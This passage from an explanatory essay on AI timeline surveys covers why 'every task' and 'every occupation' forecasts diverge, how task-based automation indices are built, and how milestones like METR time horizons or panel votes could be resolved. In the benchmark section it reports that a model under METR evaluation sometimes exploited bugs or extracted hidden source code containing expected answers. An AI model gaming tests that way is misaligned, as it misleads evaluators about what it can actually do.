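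Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." FAOL respondents could allow for wars and other catastrophes. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that a disruption would prevent it. For the clause alone to explain why the chance by 2043 was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, the chance of avoiding a disruption would have to be 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or about 7%, so respondents would have to think a catastrophe about 93% likely within 20 years. That is very hard to reconcile with the 50% chance they gave to automating sales work by the same year, since that question didn't include the clause either. The clause therefore can't have moved the dates by decades, though it may have moved them a little.

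The lead-in questions are a more serious candidate for explaining the gap. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons, and then searched for the hardest job to automate, will have that job in mind when she gives a date for FAOL. She would also contradict herself if she put FAOL earlier than the date she had just given for that job. Respondents asked about HLMI didn't have to look for the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers may be the more careful ones, because a forecast about "every" item depends on the hardest item.

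However, the lead-in questions don't explain why AI research came so late, because respondents dated that job before they tried to think of the hardest job to automate. The questions might better explain the HLMI dates, since someone who wasn't prompted to think about surgeons or researchers may not count their jobs among the tasks.

The explanation that best fits the 2023 answers is that people read "task" as something short and well specified. The survey's examples encourage this reading. According to the pooled forecasts, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, including building a payment-processing website and assembling LEGO from instructions. If "every task" means every task of that sort, 20 years is a natural answer.

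Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Assuming progress continued at the same rate, the median time to human level was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the pooled HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Perhaps researchers estimate when HLMI will arrive by thinking about research problems like the ones they work on, and estimate FAOL by thinking about people at work.

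Even the narrow reading doesn't make all the answers consistent. In the 2023 survey, one of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, got a later date than HLMI, which is supposed to include every task. Mostly different people answered the two questions, and a problem no human has solved arguably isn't a task for human workers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for such a problem was about 2054 in the 2024 round. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

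The public data would allow a first test of whether examples matter. If the software drew each person's four tasks evenly from the 39, about half of the respondents got none of the six hard tasks, meaning those that were more than ten years away. If examples matter, and people saw the tasks before the HLMI question, this group should have given earlier dates for HLMI than the respondents who got at least one hard task. If the two groups gave the same dates, the examples probably had little influence.

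### Framing, meaning or unstable opinions

Interpretations of the gap differ. Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of a single question and merges the answers into one forecast, with an even chance by 2073. This makes the gap a framing effect, in which different wordings of the same question get different answers. Grace and colleagues say the gap would seem to be a framing effect if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but that respondents may see the two as less closely connected. They say they don't know the cause.

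If respondents do see them as different events, the gap is a real forecast that machines will master separate tasks first and whole jobs much later. But another part of the survey limits how much of the gap this can explain. Respondents had to suppose that HLMI already existed and estimate how likely AI was to be *vastly* better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Leaving cost aside, this is harder than just being better at every profession, so these answers suggest that whole jobs should follow tasks within thirty years, probably sooner, which is less than half the 69-year gap.

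Finally, researchers may have no settled opinion about such distant events and make up an answer when asked. 80,000 Hours suggests that they may not have thought carefully about the questions, and Mowshowitz regards the two forecasts as contradictory. The FAOL date moved 28 years later in the 2022 round and then 48 years earlier in the 2023 round, which seems to support this explanation.

Those jumps look less erratic when measured as a share of the time remaining. Between 2022 and 2023, the time to a 50% chance fell by roughly a third for both FAOL (from 142 years to 93) and HLMI (from about 38 to 24), a shared movement that random answers wouldn't produce. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents who supplied years (p = .0052 for FAOL and .0001 for HLMI). Between 2016 and 2022, however, the time to FAOL grew by 18% while the time to HLMI shrank by about 16%, and it's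 hard to think of news about AI that would justify both changes.

The 69-year gap is probably due in part to a difference in meaning, since respondents seem to have narrower work in mind when they estimate a date for HLMI. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because few respondents would be likely to defend one that large if they saw both questions side by side.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

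The ESPAI gave people who dated "every occupation" different instructions and lead-in questions from people who dated "every task." A better experiment would vary the unit (tasks or occupations) and the lead-in questions separately and hold everything else constant.

Half of the respondents would give dates for "every task" and half for "every occupation." Within each half, the organizers would randomly assign people to one of three sets of opening questions. Some would first give dates for four short tasks and name a task they expect to be among the last. Others would do the same for four occupations. The rest would answer the same number of unrelated questions, so that no group has more chances to quit before reaching the milestone. All six groups would get the same clauses on cost, feasibility, human advantages and disruption, and all would give years for fixed probabilities. A seventh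 group would get the original FAOL questions without the disruption clause, to show whether the new sample gives similarly late dates and how much the clause affects them.

Here are invented results, in median years to a 50% chance. Each cell shows the answer for "every task", followed by the answer for "every occupation".

| Source of the gap | Unrelated questions first | Short tasks first | Occupations first |
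|---|---|---|---|
| The examples | 35 / 35 | 20 / 20 | 70 / 70 |
| The meaning of the words | 20 / 70 | 20 / 70 | 20 / 70 |
| The disruption clause | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

If the examples cause the gap, it won't matter whether people date tasks or occupations. Neither 2047 nor 2116 could then be taken as the researchers' view, since organizers could get either date by choosing what to ask first. They would have to pick examples that represent the whole range of human work, or show none. If the meaning of the words causes the gap, the two questions are both legitimate but concern different events, and merging the dates would produce a date for an event that nobody forecast. If the clause causes the gap, it disappears in all six groups, while the seventh group still gives a late date. Real results would probably combine these patterns, and the design would show how much each cause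 contributes.

Given the spread of the 2023 answers, the experiment would need about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's dates are twice as late as another's. Checking whether the lead-in changes the gap between tasks and occupations by a factor of two would take about 70 per group, or 490 people in all. That is fewer than the 774 people who answered the FAOL question alone in 2023.

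After giving a date for either tasks or occupations, a random half of the respondents in the six main groups would also give a date for the other. They would still see their first answer and could change it. If someone then says 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, they mean different things by the two, and the organizers should ask which job would remain and why. Someone who changes one answer to match the other treats the two as a single event. If most people move their date for tasks toward their date for occupations, then researchers, on brief reflection, revise the HLMI date that the press usually reports.

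The organizers would also need to ask some of the same people the original question again a month later, without showing them their earlier answers. If a person's two answers differ about as much as the answers of two different respondents, opinions are too unstable for the wording to explain much. The median might still hold steady in a large sample, because individual changes cancel out, but it wouldn't represent a view that many respondents hold.

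## Breaking occupations into lists of tasks for experts to rate

Respondents asked about "every task" have to imagine the list themselves. Survey organizers can instead take an official list of each occupation's tasks, have people rate how well machines could do each one, and combine the ratings by occupation. Labor economists use this method to estimate how many jobs AI could affect. Organizers of a timelines survey could use it too if they also asked for dates.

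### The official lists

Most of this research uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) uses version 29.2, which has 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, or about 20 each. A credit analyst's tasks, for example, include studying financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. O*NET labels tasks as core or supplementary and records how often workers do them, in seven classes from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more." It also scores whole occupations on general traits such as manual dexterity. Labor market analysts supplied the first data, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have updated them since.

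To compare countries, researchers use the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose 2008 version is called ISCO-08. The first digit of each code stands for a broad group, such as clerical support workers, and four digits identify a single occupation. Excluding the armed forces, ISCO-08 has 423 four-digit occupations with 3,265 tasks, or about eight each. It has no data on how often workers do a task or how important the task is. Some countries add more digits. Poland's six-digit version has 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks, and Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) used it in *Generative AI and Jobs* to build an index for the International Labour Organization (ILO).

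### Choosing the tasks

One person can't rate thousands of tasks, so Gmyrek and colleagues gave each respondent 35, after testing how quickly people tired, and aimed for 20 ratings per task. Covering all of O*NET with those numbers would take about 10,700 people, almost four times as many as answered the largest ESPAI.

Researchers therefore rate only a selection of tasks. Shao and colleagues kept tasks that workers do more than once a month and can finish on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computers. A language model made both judgments about computers. These filters left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Dropping every occupation with fewer than ten participating workers reduced this to 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Their database, WORKBank, therefore covers desk work but not manual work such as plumbing.

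Gmyrek and colleagues instead sampled 2,861 Polish tasks from all the broad occupational groups except the armed forces. A sample like this is good for estimating an average, or the share of tasks that machines can do. It is a poor basis for estimating when machines will be able to do every task, because that date depends on the hardest task, which a sample of one task in ten will probably miss.

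### Choosing the raters

For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues recruited 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. Workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them completely, and experts rated how far current AI could automate it. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.17), so the workers' answers can't be used to judge feasibility.

At least two experts rated each task, and the researchers arranged further reviews to narrow large differences in ratings. Agreement on capability was still only 0.539, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These experts build or study AI agents and were judging specific tasks and existing technology, so experts are unlikely to agree more when they forecast tasks decades away.

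Gmyrek and colleagues asked 1,640 people employed in Poland to rate tasks' potential for automation by generative AI, using a slider from 0 (no potential) to 100 (full potential). They removed 105 people who mostly answered "don't know," along with the remaining "don't know" answers, which left 52,558 ratings.

The raters came from the same broad group as the tasks but often lacked inside knowledge of them. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI.

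The researchers considered giving more weight to people who used AI often or did the task themselves. Both groups tended to give higher ratings, so the weights would probably have raised the scores. They decided against it because the groups were small and because it was unclear what makes a rating credible. Someone who expects AI to transform their profession may be well informed or just anxious.

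Labor market specialists later reviewed 608 of the tasks and often disagreed with the workers. For one welding task, the specialists cut the workers' average from 0.43 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For estimating a household budget, they raised it from 0.37 to 0.64. Two language models then compared the workers' and specialists' scores and proposed a final score for each task. The models also adjusted the scores of the tasks that the specialists hadn't reviewed.

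A language model scored the tasks in ISCO-08, using these results as examples. The researchers reviewed 364 tasks whose scores had changed substantially since the ILO's 2023 index, and reached a consensus through discussion on the 64 they still disagreed about. Most of the final scores are therefore a model's imitation of human judgments, and the number of ratings is only weak evidence of their accuracy.

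### From task ratings to an occupation

The rating scale should have a definite meaning. A rating of 50 on the ILO's slider could mean that AI can do half of the task, that it halves the time a person needs, or that it can do the whole task but fails half the time. Eloundou and colleagues used a more concrete test. As Schaal (2025) describes it in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, they asked whether access to GPT-4 could cut the time for a task by 50%. Researchers could check this by timing people doing the task, but a tool that halves the time still leaves a person doing the rest of the work.

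The next choice is how much weight to give each task. In an invented example, an insurance claims handler works 40 hours a week on five tasks. The ratings show how much of each task AI can do, and the last column shows how much the employer thinks each task matters.

| Task | Hours a week | Rating (0 to 100) | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims into the system | 14 | 95 | 1 |
| Check claims against policies | 10 | 85 | 3 |
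| Write to customers | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| Interview customers about disputed damage | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Approve unusual payments | 2 | 20 | 5 |

Weighted by hours, the average rating is (14 × 95 + 10 × 85 + 8 × 90 + 6 × 40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 40 = 79.5. With equal weights it is 66, and weighted by importance it is about 53. If an occupation needs an average of 70 to count as automatable, this job qualifies only when the ratings are weighted by hours.

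Under an all-tasks rule, every task must reach 70, and the job fails because the interviews and the unusual payments fall short. It would also fail Zhang and colleagues' 90% threshold, since only three of the five tasks, which make up 80% of the hours, reach 70.

The all-tasks rule can hide a large effect on employment. Suppose machines take over the first three tasks entirely and the number of claims stays the same. Each handler then has eight hours of work left, so one person can do the remaining work of five. An employer could cut four of five positions even though the occupation isn't automatable under the rule.

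The natural way to estimate how much labor machines could replace is to weight each task by the hours workers spend on it, but the official task lists don't give those hours. O*NET's frequency classes are a poor substitute, because a two-minute task done every working hour takes less than six hours a month, while a task done once a month may take two days. Gmyrek and colleagues weighted all tasks equally because they had no data on frequency or importance.

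They did account for how much the ratings vary within an occupation. To reach the highest of their four exposure levels, an occupation needs a mean rating of at least 0.6 and a mean minus standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 0.5. Thirteen occupations qualified, most of them clerical, and they account for 3.3% of employment worldwide. About a quarter of workers are in an occupation at one of the four levels.

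The claims handler's job has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, so it doesn't qualify for the highest level. The next level covers means from 0.5 up to 0.6, so the job doesn't fit there either. Read literally, the published definitions classify it as "not exposed." Anyone copying the scheme should fix this gap.

Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with descriptions of occupational tasks going back to 1850. Among occupations with the same average exposure to new technology, demand for workers held up better where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could put more effort into the others. An average alone can't distinguish a job with a few highly exposed tasks from one in which machines improve at everything.

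### Why 47% became 9%

The best-known estimate in this literature, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), came from labeling whole occupations. Frey and Osborne read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and, with machine-learning researchers, labeled each one automatable only if they thought all its tasks were. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O*NET variables that they expected to limit automation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.

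Frey and Osborne's model assigned each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. They described these occupations as potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two."

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities and 70% cutoff but looked at individual workers. They used PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work. They matched American respondents to the probabilities by occupation and estimated how the probability varied with a worker's own tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then used this relationship to predict a probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers reached 70%, and the average share across 21 OECD countries was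 also 9%.

The figure fell so far because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% probability of automation, which put all of them at high risk. But only 4% of retail salespeople do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, which are both hard to automate. The share is 24% for bookkeeping clerks, whose probability was 98%.

The cutoff then magnifies the difference. Suppose the task-based model assigns a probability of 75% to the 4 salespeople in 100 who work without such contact and 60% to the other 96. The average probability falls from 92% to about 61%, but the number of salespeople at high risk falls from 100 to 4.

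The change of unit explains only part of the gap between 47% and 9%. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found a drop from 38% to 9% in a like-for-like comparison. The other nine percentage points come from other differences between the studies, presumably in the data.

Even the remaining 29 points may not all come from real differences between jobs. When a model like this explains only part of the variation, its predictions bunch toward the middle, so fewer workers cross a high cutoff. Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to show that variation within occupations could explain the gap.

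Later estimates also varied with the method. In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used PIAAC data with finer occupational categories and the same bottlenecks as Frey and Osborne, and estimated that about 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk of automation. In *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), researchers in Austria had experts rate the country's 100 most common occupations and found that the forecast depended on their choice of statistical model.

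Looking at tasks clearly lowers the estimate, but by how much is uncertain. None of the American figures comes from asking people to rate individual tasks, and the 9% figure still depends on Frey and Osborne's labels for 70 occupations.

### The same occupations with different raters

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested how much those labels depend on who supplies them. He asked three groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, and gave them a link to a description of each. He also asked when HLMI would arrive, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of it as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human.

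| Raters | Number | Mean number of occupations at risk | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Readers of a news site | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Frey and Osborne had labeled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable, which was close to the readers' mean and above the mean of either expert group. Frey and Osborne's work may have influenced the readers, because they found the survey through an article that discussed it. The difference between the two expert groups was small enough to be due to chance.

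Experts and readers differed by less than eight occupations in how many they labeled, but by more than two decades in when they expected HLMI. People who expected HLMI later also tended to label fewer occupations. Because everyone judges the same items on a fixed list, an organizer can trace a disagreement to particular occupations, which isn't possible when respondents give only a single date for HLMI.

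Gmyrek and colleagues chose specialists in labor markets over AI developers partly because they thought technology experts tend to overstate what machines can do at work. Walsh's result complicates that reasoning, since the technology experts in his survey were more cautious than the public. However, he did not compare them with labor specialists, and neither study could check the ratings against what later happened.

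### What a list leaves out

A list of tasks tends to leave out the work of deciding what to do next, as with the hospital pharmacist. Raters don't see that work, so an occupation can get a high automation score even if machines couldn't do the whole job.

Task lists also describe only existing work, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't include tasks that AI agents will create. In the 1990s, cash machines took over routine withdrawals from bank tellers. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers moved into advice and more complex service. Someone rating a list of tellers' tasks from before the cash machine would have foreseen the loss of routine withdrawals but missed the new tasks.

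Most of these ratings describe the present, which is their most serious limit for a survey on timelines. In the first half of 2025, the WORKBank experts judged that only two of the 104 occupations, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, needed continuous human involvement in most of their tasks. Shao and colleagues expect such ratings to shift as AI improves and consider further rounds essential for tracking the change.

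A change in scores between two rounds of ratings reflects both progress in AI and raters changing their minds. AI improved between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 indexes, yet the average score for occupations fell from 0.30 to 0.29. Scores rose for some highly digital occupations, such as web developers, but fell for clerical work because the researchers decided their earlier scores for tasks like taking meeting notes had been too optimistic.

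Schaal tried to avoid this by having language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on more lasting features, such as how much people differ in ability and how much unwritten know-how a task requires. Scores like these can be used to rank tasks by how easy they should be to automate, but not to estimate the year in which a task will be automated.

To get dates, organizers would have to ask respondents for one for each task. Suppose a respondent expects machines to be able to do the claims handler's first three tasks by 2028, the interviews by 2033 and the unusual payments by 2050. If those years are treated as certain, machines could do 80% of the hours by 2028, 95% by 2033 and the whole list by 2050. The organizers could publish all three dates from the same answers, and readers could see that the seventeen years between the last two depend on a task that takes two hours a week.

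## Deciding when a milestone has been reached

A forecast that machines will manage most of a claims handler's tasks by 2028 can be hard to check. In 2028, an insurer's software might process every claim correctly but only with a clerk watching, and someone would have to decide whether that counts. A resolution rule sets out in advance who decides, on what evidence and by when. Even a careful definition needs such a rule, because people apply the same words differently to AI systems that already exist.

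The first LEAP survey, in 2025, described a "slow progress" scenario for the end of 2030. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some modern homes. According to one of the organizers, some people thought AI had already reached this level. A critic of the survey put the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. They may disagree as much about what AI can do now as about what it will be able to do by 2030, and their forecasts alone won't separate the two disagreements.

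Organizers have four main rules to choose from. The table applies each to the milestone "AI can do a software engineer's job."

| Rule | The milestone counts as reached when | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | An AI model reaches a stated score on a named test | Anyone can look up the answer | The test covers only part of the job |
| Demonstration | A lab shows AI doing the job, or could do so within a year | The rule concerns ability, not adoption | There is no evidence if no lab tries |
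| Company behavior | Employers would rather lose their engineers than the AI | Employers consider everything engineers do | Companies keep the evidence private |
| Panel vote | Most members of a named panel agree | Panelists can judge even very broad milestones | Opinion may lag behind AI or run ahead of it |

### A precise rule for part of a job

METR's time horizon, the measure behind LEAP's eight-hour question, is a benchmark rule. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the working time a human needs, not the time the model takes.

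Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value. METR's original method then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

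log odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

Here *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* is how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The log odds are 0 at 50% success and about 1.39 at 80%. If *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39 ÷ 0.6), or about five. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, so a question about "eight-hour tasks" is incomplete without a success rate.

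An AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do an engineer's day of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it timed knew little about each project beforehand, like new hires. An employee who knows the code gets more done in eight hours. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon covers only the work left after someone has decided what to build and how to tell whether it works.

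In January, one of the measure's main authors listed further limits for METR (2026). Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. None of the tasks involved interacting with a person, so a three-year horizon wouldn't show whether an AI could do someone's job for three years without a manager. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

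METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons kept growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

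Trials on real work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long on benchmarks as on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. The size of these ratios is uncertain because he had to convert other benchmark scores into horizons.

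### Judgment calls within the benchmark

Even with a numerical threshold, someone must decide which results count as successes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs or extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it without cheating six times, cheats twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 60% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 75% if it discards them and 80% if it counts them as successes.

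The set of tasks also affects when a milestone counts as reached. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the estimated doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In LEAP's question, the 80% horizon has to grow from 1.5 hours to eight, which is 2.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, that takes 13 months at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

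The human times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. Forecasts of when a horizon will pass eight hours are therefore more robust than forecasts of its length at the end of a given year.

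Organizers should also say whether the best estimate is enough to decide that a milestone has been reached. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The best estimate is below eight hours, but the interval includes eight hours.

A benchmark can also become too unreliable to show whether a milestone has been reached, even before the milestone arrives. In May 2026, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, so a question about a 40-hour horizon would have had no dependable source. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, with longer tasks available, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also skips some models, and as of its spring updates it had not included GPT-5.5. If a skipped model is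 the first to pass a threshold, the official date will be too late.

### Demonstrations that may never happen

Under the ESPAI's feasibility rule, a forecast doesn't depend on which projects labs find interesting. But judges can only observe what labs have done, and labs may never attempt some feasible tasks.

Suppose a lab starts work in January 2028 and shows a robot wiring a house that September. The task was feasible by January at the latest, and perhaps earlier if the lab could have started sooner, so a forecaster who said 2027 may have been right.

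Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in their later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. This makes the rounds comparable, and the organizers don't have to decide which tasks AI has achieved. However, respondents may disagree about whether AI can already do a task.

Zhang and colleagues required a public demonstration, which gives judges evidence to examine. Judges also need to know how many attempts the lab made and how much people helped. If a robot wires a house successfully once in fifty attempts, a video of that success shows that it can do the task, but builders still couldn't rely on it.

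### What outsiders can see of a company

No company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders would need other evidence that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to track coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of about 20.

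Estimates of uplift vary widely. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average. Kokotajlo expects uplift minus one to double every five months. To reach the milestone, uplift minus one would have to grow from 3 to 19 if the employees are right, which takes about 13 months, or from 0.2 to 19 if the study's upper figure is right, which takes about 33 months. Two judges who accept the same rule and the same trend could therefore date the milestone about 20 months apart.

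Better access helps only partly. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published its overall conclusions. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Public signs such as layoffs are easier to check, but they may have causes other than AI, such as falling sales.

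### Voting on whether AGI exists

In LEAP's AGI question, the panelists decide whether the milestone has been reached. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists under its definition. Respondents also gave the year in which they would expect this to happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

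A person with the median expert's answers would put the chance of a yes vote by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so 2050 is not an even-odds date for the vote, let alone for AGI. For a 50% chance, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The answer also mixes a forecast of AI with a forecast of opinion. For any given year, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

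P(yes vote) = P(AGI) × P(yes vote | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(yes vote | no AGI)

Suppose one respondent thinks AGI is 40% likely by 2045. She thinks most panelists are 70% likely to vote yes if AGI exists by then and 10% likely to if it doesn't, so her answer should be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34%. Another respondent thinks AGI is only 20% likely by 2045, but puts the chance of a yes vote at 90% with AGI and 20% without it. His answer should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 34%. Anyone who reads the two answers as probabilities of AGI will miss that the first respondent thinks AGI is twice as likely as the second does.

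There is still a good case for a vote, because no test covers every non-physical occupation and a panel can weigh the evidence that exists. A vote also gives organizers a result to score forecasts against. One of LEAP's authors described a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking him to predict his peers' votes, and rewarding him for accuracy, may produce a more useful answer than asking for his own verdict.

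However, the panel has to last until the question is settled. The institute planned monthly surveys through 2028, but the AGI question runs to 2100, when almost none of today's panelists will be there to vote. A majority rule also makes the date sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If 49% of panelists agree in 2045 that the milestone has been reached, and 51% agree in 2049, the rule dates the milestone to 2049, even if the system went on sale in 2044.

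### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

An earlier LEAP question about a vote led to a public dispute in November 2025. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress." The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

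Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure she will win. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing another quantity, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The critics also objected that the results left out the words "best matching." Panelists had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, so a vote for that scenario wouldn't mean AI could do everything in its description.

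The institute's researchers defended the question because it let them score forecasts, and one of them doubted that the problem had much effect on the report's main findings. By early December, they had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matched the question, but it couldn't correct the answers of anyone who had misread the question. One superforecaster said that he had misread it, and he was probably not alone, because the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder at the end.

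Suppose there are only two scenarios, A and B, and every panelist is 60% sure of A. If they had to vote now for the more likely scenario, A would get 100% of the vote, although each panelist is only 60% sure of it. Their predictions for a later vote should depend on how much they expect the panel to learn before then.

| What panelists learn before voting | A's share if A is true | A's share if B is true | Expected share for A |
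|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Enough for half of them to recognize B | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The expected share equals the probability only in the last row. Even there, the actual share will be either 100% or 0%, and the best answer depends on the scoring. With squared error, which LEAP used, the best answer is the average, 60%, but with absolute error it would be 100%.

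The bias can also go the other way. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should predict a share of 36%. Organizers can avoid confusing the two numbers by asking each respondent for both her own probability and the share she expects. They can then score the expected share and report the probability as her view of AI.

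### Testing a definition before fieldwork

Borderline cases reveal many of these problems before anyone takes the survey. Here are four invented cases for LEAP's AGI definition, with invented verdicts from three judges on whether AGI exists. In each case, the system meets every condition that isn't mentioned.

| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Phrase in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fifty chosen companies may buy the system | Yes | No | Yes | "Commercially available" |
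| Five separate products together cover every occupation | No | No | Yes | "AI system" |
| An attempt costs four times a worker's pay, and half the attempts fail | No | Yes | No | "Inference cost" |
| The system does 95% of tasks in every occupation but one, where it does 80% | No | No | No | None |

The third case shows why it matters whether cost is counted per attempt or per success. Each attempt is within the limit of five times human cost, but each success costs eight times what a human would.

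A team can work through this checklist before sending out its survey:

1. Apply the definition to today's best AI systems. If judges disagree about whether AI already meets it, rewrite it before asking about the future.
2. Name who will decide, on what date, and who or what will take over if the panel or benchmark no longer exists.
3. For a benchmark, state the version, the success rate, the treatment of cheating and whether the best estimate is enough. Decide what to do if nobody tests the leading model.
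4. For a demonstration, state how many attempts and how much human help to allow, and what follows if no lab tries.
5. For company behavior, choose evidence that outsiders can see, and decide how to separate what AI can do from what it costs.
6. For a vote, fix the voters, the wording and the threshold. Have the voters say when AI reached the milestone as well as whether it did.
7. Write at least a dozen borderline cases that cover every condition in the definition. Give them to three or more judges who did not write it, and have them decide separately and note the phrase that settled each case.
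8. Count the unanimous verdicts. Three judges who guessed yes or no at random would agree on a quarter of the cases, so agreement on three out of twelve is no better than chance.
9. Rewrite the phrases that divided the judges, then test the new version on fresh cases.
10. Draft the sentence that will announce the result, and check that it describes the same quantity as the question.

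## Combining answers when every respondent counts equally

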